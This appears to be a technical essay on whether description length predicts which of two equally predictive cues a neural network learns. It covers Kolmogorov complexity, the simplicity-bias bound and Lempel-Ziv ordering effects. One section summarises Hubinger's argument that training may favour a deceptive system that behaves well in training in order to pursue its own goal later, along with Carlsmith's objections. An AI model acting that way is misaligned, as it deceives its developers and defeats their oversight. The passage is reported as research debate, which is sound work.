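# Why description-length predictions about neural networks are rarely tested by setting two cues against each other

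## Description length, cues and the prediction that joins them

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. The examples rarely determine what the network should do with other inputs, because a large network could fit the examples with any of an enormous number of functions that give different outputs elsewhere. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to end up with the simpler functions among those that fit.

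One influential account of simplicity in neural networks borrows its definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures how simple an object is by the length of its shortest description. If networks favour functions with short descriptions, it should be possible to predict which of two patterns in the training data a network will learn by comparing their description lengths. Researchers have seldom tested this directly by choosing two patterns, fixing their description lengths beforehand and training a network on data that both patterns fit.

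### Kolmogorov complexity

Consider two strings of 32 binary digits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000110111100101000111010110

A person could dictate the first over the telephone as "01, sixteen times". The second has no obvious pattern, and the caller would probably have to read out every digit. Kolmogorov complexity turns this difference into a number. Take a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program, and write its programs as binary strings. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

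K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U(p) is the output of program p, and |p| is the number of bits in p. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes the quantity as roughly the "compressed size" of the string. The quantity is the ideal case of description length, which is the number of bits an object takes under a stated code.

Few strings have short descriptions. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, so fewer than 2^m strings can have a complexity below m. Of all 128-bit strings, fewer than one in 128 has a complexity below 121. Nearly all strings are like the second example, in that no program much shorter than the string will print it.

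The definition depends on the choice of U. An engineer could build a universal computer that prints the irregular string above on receiving a single digit. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that K measured on U and on V differs by at most c for every string. To prove this, we can write an interpreter for V's programs in U's language and put it in front of any program for V. U can run the combination, which is longer than the original program only by the length of the interpreter, and that length is the same for every string. Shen compares this construction to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file that carries its own decompression program.

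The theorem is more reassuring for long strings than for short ones. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Andrey Kolmogorov's view that for "reasonable" choices of computer, the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* has what amounts to a unique value. The novel runs to millions of characters, so an interpreter of a few thousand bits adds a negligible amount, but that interpreter is much longer than a string of 128 bits, a common size in experiments on networks. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that a given string's complexities on two machines can differ by any amount if one picks the machines after seeing the string. A change of computer can also shift the gap between two strings' complexities, K(x) − K(y), by as much as 2c, so a small gap can change sign.

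There is a further difficulty, which is that no algorithm computes K(x) for every x. The obvious method would run every program up to about the length of x and keep the shortest one that prints x. Some of those programs never stop, however, and as *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) explains, no general procedure can identify which. Nor can a cleverer method exist. Suppose it did. A program could then use it to search for the first string with a complexity above one million, and print that string. The program would consist of a fixed amount of search code plus the twenty digits that spell one million in binary, so it would be far shorter than a million bits, and yet it would print a string that no program so short can print. (If the search code itself ran to more than a million bits, a larger target would restore the contradiction.)

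Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to get, because any program that prints x proves that K(x) is no greater than the program's length. Running all programs for longer and longer gives estimates that never rise and eventually reach K(x), but there is no general way to tell when they have reached it. Lower bounds are harder to prove. Shen's survey includes a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that any given formal system of mathematics has a ceiling, and the system cannot prove that any specific string has complexity above it. Experimenters therefore use a complexity proxy, a computable quantity that replaces K, such as the Lempel-Ziv complexity that underlies common file compressors.

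### From weights to functions to strings

Kolmogorov complexity applies to strings, so to measure the complexity of the function a network computes, we first have to write that function as a string. This is simple for Boolean functions, which take a fixed number of binary inputs and return 0 or 1. We write down the function's output for every possible input, in a fixed order, and the resulting string is the function's truth table. Three binary inputs have eight possible combinations, so every function of three inputs becomes a string of eight digits.

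| Function | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of the inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity (1 if the number of ones is odd) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With three inputs, the truth table for "copy the first input" is 00001111 and the one for parity is 01101001. There are 2^8, or 256, such functions. With seven inputs, the truth table has 128 digits, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 followed by 38 zeros.

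The link between weights and functions comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. Many settings give the same function. For example, a network that copies its first input will usually still do so after a small change to one of its weights. Each function therefore corresponds to a region of the space of possible weights, and these regions can differ in size.

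One can compare the sizes by drawing weights at random, writing down the truth table of the resulting network, and repeating this many times. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), the prior over functions. It is a prior in the statistical sense because it describes the network before training. If every function of seven inputs were equally likely, each would have a probability of 2^-128, and an experimenter would not expect to draw the same one twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the prior is very far from even, and that P(f) has an upper bound that falls exponentially as the description of f gets longer (the simplicity-bias bound).

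Predicting the result of training from a claim about random weights requires a further assumption. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, samples roughly evenly from the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly. If so, training is more likely to produce a function when a larger share of those settings correspond to it.

### Setting cues against each other

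A cue is a property of the input that can be used to predict the label. In photographs of animals, body shape is a cue, and so is the background. A cue's predictivity is the fraction of training examples on which it gives the right label.

Suppose a training set contains only red circles labelled A and blue squares labelled B. Colour and shape both have a predictivity of 100 per cent. A network that responds only to colour and one that responds only to shape will both label these images correctly, so tests on similar images cannot distinguish them. A blue circle can, because the first network will output B and the second will output A. An experiment has a competing-cue design if its training data fit two or more cues and those cues predict different labels for its test inputs.

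Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built such a design for images. They modelled it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which psychologists observe which rule a person uses to sort cards. In their illustration, size, shape and colour always agree in training. At test time the network is given a small blue triangle, whose size corresponds to label 1, its shape to label 2 and its colour to label 3, so the network's answer shows which cue it used. They score the network on every combination of the cues' values. With L possible values per cue, a network that follows colour perfectly scores 100 per cent when colour defines the right answer and 1/L when shape does. In the example of the circles and squares, it would get all four combinations right by colour and two of the four by shape.

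It is important to the design that both cues predict the label equally well. If colour matched the label on only 90 of 100 training images while shape matched on all of them, a network might settle on shape because shape is more accurate, regardless of how long the two descriptions are. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures both accuracy and simplicity in bits, by adding the length of a model's description to the number of bits needed to encode the labels with that model's help. The description is counted only once, but a less predictive model needs extra bits for every example, so an unreliable cue with a short description loses its advantage as the training set grows. When both cues predict the label perfectly, encoding the labels takes the same number of bits with either cue, so the totals differ only in the length of the descriptions.

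The design also works with truth tables. "Copy the first input" and parity give the same answers (0, 0, 1 and 1) on the four inputs 000, 011, 100 and 111, but disagree on all of the other four. A network trained on the first four can therefore be tested on the rest to see which function it follows. It might follow neither. The training data leave four outputs unspecified, so 2^4, or 16, functions fit the data, including the two cues.

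### The prediction

Informally, the prediction is that when two cues predict the training labels equally well, the network will rely on the cue with the shorter description. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) already teaches something close to this. It defines shortcut bias, or simplicity bias, as a model's preference for easier cues when several cues would give perfect accuracy, and cites Kolmogorov complexity to explain why colour counts as easy. Scimeca and colleagues derive the preference from the prior over functions, arguing that simple functions take up more of the weight space, so solutions that rely on simple cues are easier to find.

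The prediction has content only if researchers measure "shorter" without looking at what the network does. Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), warns against "trivial simplicity", which means calling a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability. On that usage, "networks prefer simple functions" is true by definition. Sterkenburg gives the mathematical reason why this circularity is always possible. Probabilities and code lengths convert into each other, with likelier objects getting shorter codes, so every predictor favours simplicity under some code. Researchers must therefore choose the code before they see what the network does.

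The prediction could also be false, because a cue with a very short description could still be hard for a particular architecture to pick up. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares what makes a solution easy for a network with what makes speech easy for people. Speakers tend to save effort, as when "plane" replaces "airplane", but effort depends on the anatomy of the mouth and the languages a person already knows, not on word length alone. Similarly, what is easy for a network depends on its architecture and training data.

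### Why the question matters

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a network scores well by relying on a cue its designers did not intend it to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* mentions networks that detect grass instead of cows, or a metal token in an X-ray image instead of pneumonia. Marty and colleagues use the example of a classifier that should separate water birds from land birds but relies on the background, so it fails when a water bird stands on land. Simplicity bias is a common explanation for such failures, and *Neural Redshift* (2024) defines shortcut learning as what happens when this bias makes a model rely on simple, spurious features and miss the more complex target. If description length determined which cue a network uses, engineers could estimate in advance which shortcuts networks are likely to learn from a dataset.

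The same reasoning appears in arguments about the goals of future AI systems. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, extends a choice between colour and shape to a choice between goals, and defines simplicity as the length of the code for the algorithm that a network implements. Hubinger argued that a system with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well during training, so that it can pursue that goal later. Training can therefore settle on whichever long-term goal is shortest to write down. A system that truly shares its developers' aims has to encode those aims or some way of locating them, so Hubinger concluded that the deceptive system is simpler when the aims are complicated.

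Carlsmith accepts that such a system could probably have a simpler goal, but doubts that the difference is large. Any capable system will already represent its developers' aims in its model of the world, so the only extra description length is what it takes to point to them. If the system has 2^50 concepts, an efficient code can point to an average one in 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of a network with a trillion weights. He also questions whether the constant in the invariance theorem is harmless here, since the argument compares particular goals. He points out the odd consequence that, if training selected hard enough for short descriptions, a system trained entirely on collecting gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the shortest long-term goal available.

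## What the theory predicts for a choice between two cues

The mathematical argument for the prediction starts with a theorem about computers that run random programs. A group of physicists adapted the theorem to a much wider class of systems and then argued that this class includes neural networks. The adapted version is weaker, and it lacks the half of the theorem that would predict which of two given cues a network will use.

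### Random programs

Suppose we feed a universal computer random bits from coin tosses until it has read a complete program, then let the program run. Let P(x) be the probability that the computer prints x and stops. To ensure that these probabilities sum to at most 1, we require that no program be the beginning of another, which changes K(x) by at most a logarithmic term. A given 10-bit program then comes up once in 2^10, or 1,024, attempts on average. The shortest program that prints x has length K(x), so P(x) is at least 2^-K(x).

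Longer programs that print x also add to its probability, and there could be a great many of them. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that together they never add more than a constant factor. His coding theorem states that

2^(-K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x)+c)

where c does not depend on x. Because the theorem limits P(x) from both sides, it can put two strings in order. If K(x) is smaller than K(y) by more than c bits, x is certain to be the more probable of the two.

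### From programs to networks

Unlike a universal computer with a random program, a neural network with random weights performs a fixed kind of calculation and always finishes. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a version of the theorem for systems like this, which map each of a finite set of inputs to one of a finite set of outputs.

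Their argument is about codes. Take such a map, call it g, run it on every possible input, and tabulate how often each output appears. A standard construction then gives each output x a codeword of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, so that common outputs get short codewords. An output that one input in eight produces gets a codeword of 4 bits. Anyone who has the map can rebuild the table and look the codeword up, so the codeword is a description of x, and the shortest description cannot be much longer than it. Rearranging gives

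P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x|g,n)+c)

where n measures the number of inputs and K(x|g,n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when g and n come free of charge. A common output must therefore be simple. The reverse does not follow, because a rare output may have a short description that makes no use of the table, such as "all zeros".

Two more steps lead to the simplicity-bias bound. If the map itself is simple, supplying it free of charge saves little, so K(x|g,n) is close to K(x). Dingle and his co-authors then replaced K with a complexity proxy and introduced two constants to absorb the errors:

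P(x) ≤ 2^(-aK(x)+b)

(Some of the papers write −b.) The papers call this last form an ansatz, a working assumption that they justify by testing. They estimate a by dividing log2 of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity of any output, and assume b is about zero unless data suggest otherwise.

The bound has five conditions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the parameter-function map, which assigns a function to each setting of the weights, meets them all.

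| Condition | Requirement | Argument for networks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple map | Describing the map takes far fewer bits than describing a typical output | The recipe is short: read the weights, fill in the architecture, evaluate it on every input |
| Redundancy | Many more inputs than outputs | A network has far more settings of its weights than functions |
| Many outputs | Enough outputs to avoid small-number effects | Seven binary inputs already give 2^128 functions |
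| Nonlinearity | The map is not linear, since linear maps favour no output | The parameter-function map is plainly nonlinear |
| Few pseudorandom outputs | The map does not mainly produce strings, like the digits of π, that are simple but look random to a compressor | Sampling turned up no function with both high probability and high Lempel-Ziv complexity |

The argument for redundancy is easy to accept because the sampled network has far more possible parameter settings than functions it can compute. With seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units, it has 2,001 weights and biases, so this is true even if each is stored in only a few bits.

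The argument about simplicity requires the program that builds and evaluates a network to be much shorter than a typical truth table. This holds when there are many input variables, because the program's length grows with the logarithm of their number, while a typical truth table doubles in length with each variable added. With seven variables, the program would have to be much shorter than 128 bits, or sixteen characters of text, which seems implausible on any ordinary computer. Dingle and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. They can prove their results only for large outputs, but they conjecture that the results hold approximately for much smaller ones.

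They also tested a map that is not simple. They filled a 32-by-32 grid with random entries of 1 and −1, multiplied input vectors by it, and set each component of the result to 0 or 1 according to its sign, much as a layer of a simple neural network does. Over half the inputs produced fewer than 0.1 per cent of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the bias was unrelated to complexity. The 1,024 random entries determined which outputs came up often. By the same reasoning, the bound gives little guidance about a network that starts from weights shaped by earlier training, because a description of the map would have to include those weights.

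Valle Pérez and colleagues consider the condition on pseudorandom outputs the least understood. Their main evidence for it is that no complex function turned up often in their samples. The bound predicts the same result, so the evidence for the condition is largely the same as the evidence for the bound.

A network can meet every condition without preferring simple functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues write that the arguments "do not prove that maps are biased", only that any bias will follow the bound. The bound is lowest for the most complex outputs, where it is about one divided by the number of outputs. A network that produced all 2^128 functions equally often would therefore satisfy the bound and have no preference between any two cues.

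### The odds of one cue over another

Suppose f1 and f2 are the functions that follow cue 1 and cue 2 exactly, and both fit the training set S. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use Bayes' rule to connect the prior with the result of training:

P(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

Since they consider only networks that fit the training data perfectly, P(S|f) is 1 for a function that gets every training label right and 0 for any other. P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit, and it is the same for both cues. If training samples the fitting functions in proportion to the prior, which experiments support only as a first approximation, the odds are

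P(f1|S) / P(f2|S) = P(f1) / P(f2)

The training data rule functions out, but they do not change the relative chances of those that remain.

To bring in description length, let K1 and K2 be the complexities of f1 and f2, and let Δ1 and Δ2 be the distances of their probabilities below the bound, in bits. A function with Δ = 3 is 2^3, or 8, times less probable than the bound permits. Then P(f1) = 2^(-aK1+b-Δ1), with a matching expression for f2, and the constant b cancels:

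P(f1) / P(f2) = 2^(a(K2−K1) − (Δ1−Δ2))

If both functions lie on the bound, or equally far below it, the second term vanishes and the odds are 2^(a(K2−K1)). The informal prediction rests on this formula. With a = 1, the odds favor a cue that is 10 bits simpler by 1,024 to 1. The prediction weakens quickly as a falls. Dingle and colleagues estimated a at 0.32 for a map from RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into, which would give odds of about 9 to 1 for the same gap. For a model of plant growth they estimated 0.13, or odds of about 5 to 2. The gap also has to show up in the proxy, and Lempel-Ziv complexity changes in steps of several bits.

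The bound guarantees only that Δ1 and Δ2 are not negative. Suppose cue 1 is 10 bits simpler and a = 1, but f1 lies 15 bits below the bound while f2 lies on it. The odds are then 32 to 1 in favor of the more complex cue, even though both functions satisfy the inequality. If a competing-cue experiment favored the more complex cue, the result would count against the informal prediction but would not contradict the bound.

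A cue can fall this far below the bound even though a randomly drawn function rarely does. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, showed that the total probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound is at most about 2^(-Δ+1). Randomly drawn weights should therefore give a function 10 or more bits below the bound no more than about once in 500 draws. But experimenters choose cues because they are easy to describe or convenient to build into a dataset, and the guarantee does not cover functions chosen this way. According to the 2018 paper, an output picked uniformly at random from the list of all outputs is also unlikely to be close to the bound.

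### Simple outputs that rarely occur

Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple but improbable outputs in essentially every map that researchers had examined for simplicity bias, including neural networks, and recommended assuming by default that they exist. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* (2024) treats the abundance of such outputs as a signature of simplicity bias.

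A faulty complexity measure could not easily produce this pattern. If Lempel-Ziv complexity missed a regularity, it would rate a simple output as complex, and the output would appear above the bound instead of below it. Incomplete sampling does not explain it either, since the pattern also appears in maps for which researchers ran every possible input.

Dingle and colleagues (2020) describe these outputs as patterns that are simple but that the particular map "is not good at generating". They compare two symmetric RNA structures with the same estimated complexity, one of which is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds, which are physically hard to form. A factor of 560 is about 9 bits, so in a choice between these two structures, Δ1 − Δ2 would be about 9 and K2 − K1 would be zero.

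Alaskandarani and Dingle give a similar example from economic time series, which they converted to binary by writing 1 for each value above the series' average. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones was about a thousand times as probable as a run of ones with a single zero in the middle, although the two strings had the same estimated complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first string, while the second requires a sudden dip and an immediate recovery.

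For neural networks, the clearest case is a function that an architecture cannot compute. The perceptron, a network with a single layer, adds up its weighted inputs and a constant and outputs 1 if the total is positive. It cannot compute parity. With two inputs, parity requires positive totals for 01 and 10 but not for 00 and 11, which is impossible because the two pairs of totals have the same sum. Parity has a very short program, yet its probability is zero however the random weights are chosen. Deeper networks can compute parity, so its probability is not zero for them, but the bound does not show how small it is.

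The 2018 paper nevertheless states that the bound predicts which of two outputs is more probable from their complexities alone. This does not follow from the bound, for the reasons above, but it works fairly well as a rule of thumb. Alaskandarani and Dingle tested it on four maps. For each map, they took 10,000 pairs of outputs and guessed that the simpler output was more probable, or guessed at random when the complexities were equal. They chose pairs both by running the map on random inputs and by sampling uniformly from the list of known outputs.

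| Map | Correct guesses, outputs from random inputs | Correct guesses, outputs picked evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Small machine with fixed memory | 79% | 63% |
| Economic time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA folding | 78% | 71% |
| Random polynomial curves | 82% | 73% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent. The 63 per cent is the most reliable figure in the last column, because only the small machine had a nearly complete list of outputs, and Alaskandarani and Dingle say the other three are probably too high. None of the four maps is a neural network, but if networks behave similarly, we should expect the simpler cue to win in most pairs of cues and the more complex one to win in a fair number, so testing a single pair would tell us very little.

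Other work has tried to use the bound as an estimate of the probability itself. For example, *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) sets a = 1 and b = 0, and describes the resulting predictions as "sometimes quite poor", though better than none.

Accounting for the complexity of the map's inputs can improve the estimates. The 2020 paper proves that an output's probability can lie far below the bound only if all the inputs that produce it are unusually simple. For a network, this means that the weight settings behind a simple but improbable function must have a pattern of their own. Dingle and colleagues checked this on a perceptron with seven inputs, storing each weight in 3 bits so that they could run all 2^24, or about 17 million, settings. The correction tightened the estimates clearly for RNA but less so for the perceptron. It also requires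 going through a particular network's weights, so it cannot be calculated from the descriptions of the two cues alone.

### A cue is a set of functions

So far, following a cue has meant computing exactly one function. Few experimenters would insist on that. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64, which leaves 2^64 functions that fit the training data. Suppose we use the same split for a competing-cue experiment and say that a network follows a cue if it departs from the cue's labels on at most three of the 64 held-out inputs. The number of ways to label those inputs that count as following the cue is

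1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 = 43,745

for zero, one, two and three errors respectively. This is about 2^15.4. If the two cues disagree on six or fewer of the held-out inputs, some labellings count as following both, so the cues need to disagree on at least seven.

The odds now depend on the prior mass of each set, which is the sum of P(f) over all 43,745 functions in it. Mingard and colleagues use such a sum to calculate the probability that a random network has a given complexity. They point out that the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, which can cancel out the decrease in each function's probability as K grows. Many improbable functions can therefore have as much total probability as a few probable ones.

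How much the near-misses matter depends on a. We can describe a function with three errors by describing the cue and then listing the exceptions, which takes about 15.3 more bits because there are 41,664 possible sets of three. Suppose that each near-miss is more complex than the exact function by just the number of bits needed to specify its exceptions, and that all the functions lie on the bound. With a = 1, each function with three errors is about 41,664 times less probable than the exact function, so together they are about as probable as the exact function. The functions with one error are also about as probable as a group, and so are those with two, so the whole set, including the exact function, has about four times the prior probability of the exact function. With a = 0.5, the functions with three errors are together about 204 times as probable as the exact function, so a network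 that follows the cue will almost always do so imperfectly.

These factors would cancel and leave the odds unchanged if both cues had the same kind of neighbours, but they may not. Suppose cue 2 is a simple rule with two exceptions, both among the held-out inputs. The rule without its exceptions fits the training data and is only two errors away, so it belongs to cue 2's set. If f1 has a prior of 2^-20 and f2 a prior of 2^-24, f1 is 16 times as probable. But if the rule without exceptions has a prior of 2^-18 and the other near-misses are negligible, cue 2 wins by about 4 to 1. A prediction based on the complexities of the two exact truth tables would therefore be wrong, even though every function lay on the bound.

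The odds also don't determine whether the network will follow either cue. Each set contains only about two in every 10^15 of the functions that fit, and a third function more probable than both cues could have most of the prior mass.

### The smallest network that computes a function

A separate line of theory concerns the size of weights instead of random draws. Weight decay, commonly used in training, penalises a network for having large weights. Musat (2026), in *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that the smallest total weight a network can have while computing a given function depends on the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

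The proof covers looped transformers. A transformer is the architecture behind most language models, and a looped one applies the same block of calculations repeatedly until it signals that it has finished. In Musat's version, the network's working memory grows by one position at each step, so it can simulate any computer. Each weight must also come from a fixed, finite set of values. The result would fail without this restriction, because a single small number with unlimited digits could hold any amount of information. The restriction also gives nonzero weights a minimum size δ, so keeping the total size of the weights small means keeping most of them at zero.

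Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of the weights' sizes, each raised to a fixed power p, over all such networks that compute f. (Weight decay usually penalises the sum for p = 2.) An earlier version of the paper placed the number of nonzero weights between two limits that differ by a logarithmic factor. A revision of November 2026 sharpens this to

N(f) ≈ δ^p K(f) / log2 K(f)

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows without limit. The logarithm arises because the position of a nonzero weight carries information. In a large grid that consists mostly of zeros, saying where one nonzero entry sits takes roughly log2 K(f) bits, so each such weight can store that many bits of a program. Musat's construction writes the shortest program for f into a grid in this way, adds a small circuit that reads the grid, and passes the program to a fixed interpreter that runs it.

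The right-hand side grows with K(f), except at very small values, so the formula can order two cues if its error is small compared with the difference in their complexities. For example, cues with complexities of 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 bits differ by 1 per cent, so the formula orders them only if its relative error at that size is well below 1 per cent. The theorem guarantees only that the error eventually becomes this small as complexity grows. If one cue is twice as complex as the other and both are complex enough, the simpler one has the smaller minimum weight.

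For truth tables of 128 digits, the formula's error terms are much larger than its main term. The main term for a 128-bit program is 128/7, or about 18 nonzero weights. The circuit that reads a grid with b rows and b columns needs up to 11b + 10 more. A grid needs at least 12 rows to hold 128 binary digits, and with 12 rows the reading circuit needs up to 142 weights. The interpreter adds more. The grid size that Musat chooses for the proof suits only programs longer than about 65,536 bits. A cue such as "copy the first input" would not need a stored program or an interpreter, and the fewest nonzero weights that can implement it depends on what the architecture can do directly. Musat describes the result in the earlier version as "conceptual rather than predictive at small scales".

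The theorem also describes the best possible network, which training may not find. It does not support the argument from random weights either. Musat considers ever larger networks whose weights are drawn independently, and shows that if the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability that the total weight stays below any fixed value falls to zero.

Even perfect training would not guarantee that a network learns the simpler cue. Musat proves that the function minimising the training loss plus a suitably chosen weight penalty has nearly the shortest possible total description, counting both the function and the labels. The ratio of the two lengths tends to 1, but Musat notes that this function need not be the one with the shortest description. If the difference in description length between two perfectly predictive cues, K2 − K1, is a small enough fraction of the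 total, the theorem is consistent with the network learning either one.

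## How compression measures depend on the way a function is written down

The odds formula requires the complexities of two functions, but compressors measure strings. The string is usually the function's truth table, which depends on the order in which the experimenter lists the inputs. The choice of order barely affects Kolmogorov complexity, as long as a short program can generate that order. But it can greatly change the computable measures used in its place, sometimes enough to reverse which of two cues counts as simpler.

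### The Lempel-Ziv parse

Most experiments on Boolean functions use a measure based on a 1976 algorithm by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, often called LZ76. The algorithm splits a string into words from left to right. Each word is the longest passage that can be copied from an earlier starting point in the string, plus one more digit. The copied passage may overlap the word being built, so a long run of zeros needs only one word after the initial zero. The last word may lack the extra digit because the string has ended.

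Take the truth table for the majority of three inputs, 00010111. The first word is 0, since there is nothing to copy. Next come two zeros, which can be copied, and a 1, which makes the word 001. The passage 01 has now appeared, so the next word is 01 plus one digit, 011. A single 1 remains. The parse is

0 | 001 | 011 | 1

which is four words. Read backwards, the string is 11101000 and again gives four words.

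Valle Pérez and colleagues turn these counts into a complexity in bits. If N(x) is the number of words in a string x of length n, and x' is the same string backwards, then

K_LZ(x) = log2(n) × [N(x) + N(x')] / 2

except that a string of only zeros or only ones gets log2(n). The factor log2(n) is roughly the cost of pointing to the place where a copied passage begins. For the majority function, the formula gives 3 × 4 = 12 bits, although the truth table itself has only 8 digits. Such overshoots are common for short strings, because the pointers cost more than the copying saves.

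With seven inputs, n is 128 and log2(n) is 7. The average of the forward and backward word counts can change by half a word, so the measure moves in steps of 3.5 bits. For example, the function that outputs 1 only when all seven inputs are 1 has a truth table of 127 zeros followed by a 1. It has two words forwards and three backwards, which gives 17.5 bits. The function that copies the first input has three words in both directions, which gives 21 bits. If a = 1 in the simplicity-bias bound, one step changes the predicted odds between two cues by a factor of about 11.

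In *Model selection in hybrid quantum neural networks*, Wadhwa, Bhowmick and colleagues (2026) applied the formula to transformers that contain simulated quantum circuits. They drew 100,000 random settings of each design's parameters, wrote down the resulting functions of five inputs as strings of 32 digits, and scored each design by how simple its functions tended to be. The formula gave some functions scores slightly above 32 bits. In image classification, designs with a stronger preference for simple functions tended to be more accurate after training (rank correlation 0.63 on test images). Errors in scoring individual functions may partly cancel in this comparison because it averages over many functions, whereas a contest between two cues depends on just two scores.

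### Renaming the inputs

With four inputs, a truth table has 16 digits and each word costs 4 bits, so we can do the parses by hand. If we list the inputs in numerical order, from 0000 to 1111, "output the first input" is eight zeros followed by eight ones:

0 | 00000001 | 1111111

"Output the second input" alternates between runs of four:

0 | 0001 | 1110 | 0001111

The word counts are the same backwards. "Output the first input" therefore gets 12 bits and "output the second input" gets 16.

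Swapping the names of the first two inputs turns each function into the other, so nothing about the functions themselves justifies this difference. They also have the same prior probability P(f) under a fully connected network with random weights, provided the first-layer weights are independent draws from one distribution. Swapping the weights attached to the two inputs turns a network that copies the first input into one that copies the second, and both settings of the weights are equally likely.

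With seven inputs, "copy the first input" and "copy the last input" get 21 bits each, while copying any of the other five gets 28. At a = 1, this 7-bit gap would make each of the first two functions 128 times as likely as each of the others, but all seven are equally likely. Sampling also shows this symmetry. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) drew random weights for a perceptron with seven inputs and compared functions with the same number of ones in their truth tables. In one such group, the seven most probable functions were 0101… (copy the last input) and the six functions that each copy one of the other inputs.

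An experimenter could remove this problem by giving each function the lowest score it gets under any renaming of its inputs. Seven inputs can be renamed in only 5,040 ways, so this takes little computation. All seven copying functions would then score 21 bits. But a truth table can also be reordered in ways that no renaming produces.

### Are simple orderings harmless?

Compression could not measure a function's complexity if the inputs could be listed in any order. Any function that outputs 1 on exactly half of its 128 inputs, however irregular, has a truth table of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones if the inputs that give 0 are listed first. The function "copy the first input" produces the same string in the standard order.

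The saving is illusory, because a full description must also include the ordering. There are 128! ways to order 128 inputs, so specifying an arbitrary ordering takes log2(128!), or about 716 bits, more than five times the length of the 128-bit truth table. Even a shorter description, specifying only which 64 inputs come first, takes about 124 bits and saves almost nothing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the inputs is not a property of the function and may affect Lempel-Ziv complexity, but they say that for simple orderings, such as numerical order, "it has a negligible effect". For Kolmogorov complexity, this is a good argument. Reordering the inputs changes the complexity by no more than the length of a short reordering routine, just as the invariance theorem limits the effect of changing languages to the length of an interpreter. Lempel-Ziv complexity has no such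 guarantee, because the parse can only copy earlier passages and cannot undo a reordering.

We can test the reply with a Gray code, an ordering in which each input string differs from the previous one in a single digit. For three inputs, it runs 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. A Gray code is about as simple as numerical order, and one line of code converts between them. Since exactly one digit changes at each step, the parity function alternates between 0 and 1. The Lempel-Ziv formula gives the following complexities for five functions of four inputs.

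| Function | Numerical order | Gray code |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first input | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Copy the second input | 16 bits | 16 bits |
| Copy the third input | 16 bits | 20 bits |
| Copy the fourth input | 12 bits | 16 bits |
| Parity | 28 bits | 12 bits |

Copying the fourth input is 16 bits simpler than parity when the truth table is listed in numerical order, but parity is 4 bits simpler when the table is in Gray code order. Two researchers who chose different orders, both equally simple, would therefore make opposite predictions about which cue a network will learn.

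The effect grows with the number of inputs. With seven inputs, parity's output string splits into 13 words and scores 91 bits when the inputs are listed in numerical order, but it splits into three words and scores 21 bits when they are listed in Gray code order.

Whether these errors matter depends on what the measure is for. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated from a fit to their samples that the probabilities of individual functions span 39 orders of magnitude, or about 130 bits. On a graph with that range, moving a function by 7 bits changes little. Parity would move much further, but functions like it are rare. Most functions have no short description in either order, so a broad relation between probability and complexity can survive a change of ordering. A competing-cue experiment lacks this protection, especially since experimenters tend to choose regular, easily described functions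 as cues, and their scores can change most.

Even with a sensible ordering, a compressor can miss structure, as it does with the digits of π. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the networks they trained generalised on some functions that had maximal Lempel-Ziv complexity but were not random. They took this as a sign that the networks' bias follows a stronger notion of complexity than the Lempel-Ziv measure.

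### Measures that ignore the order

Some complexity measures do not depend on the order of the truth table at all. Valle Pérez and colleagues used four of them alongside Lempel-Ziv complexity:

- Entropy measures how evenly the outputs are split between 0 and 1.
- Boolean complexity counts the operations in the smallest expression for the function, where the expression must be a list of "and" terms joined by "or".
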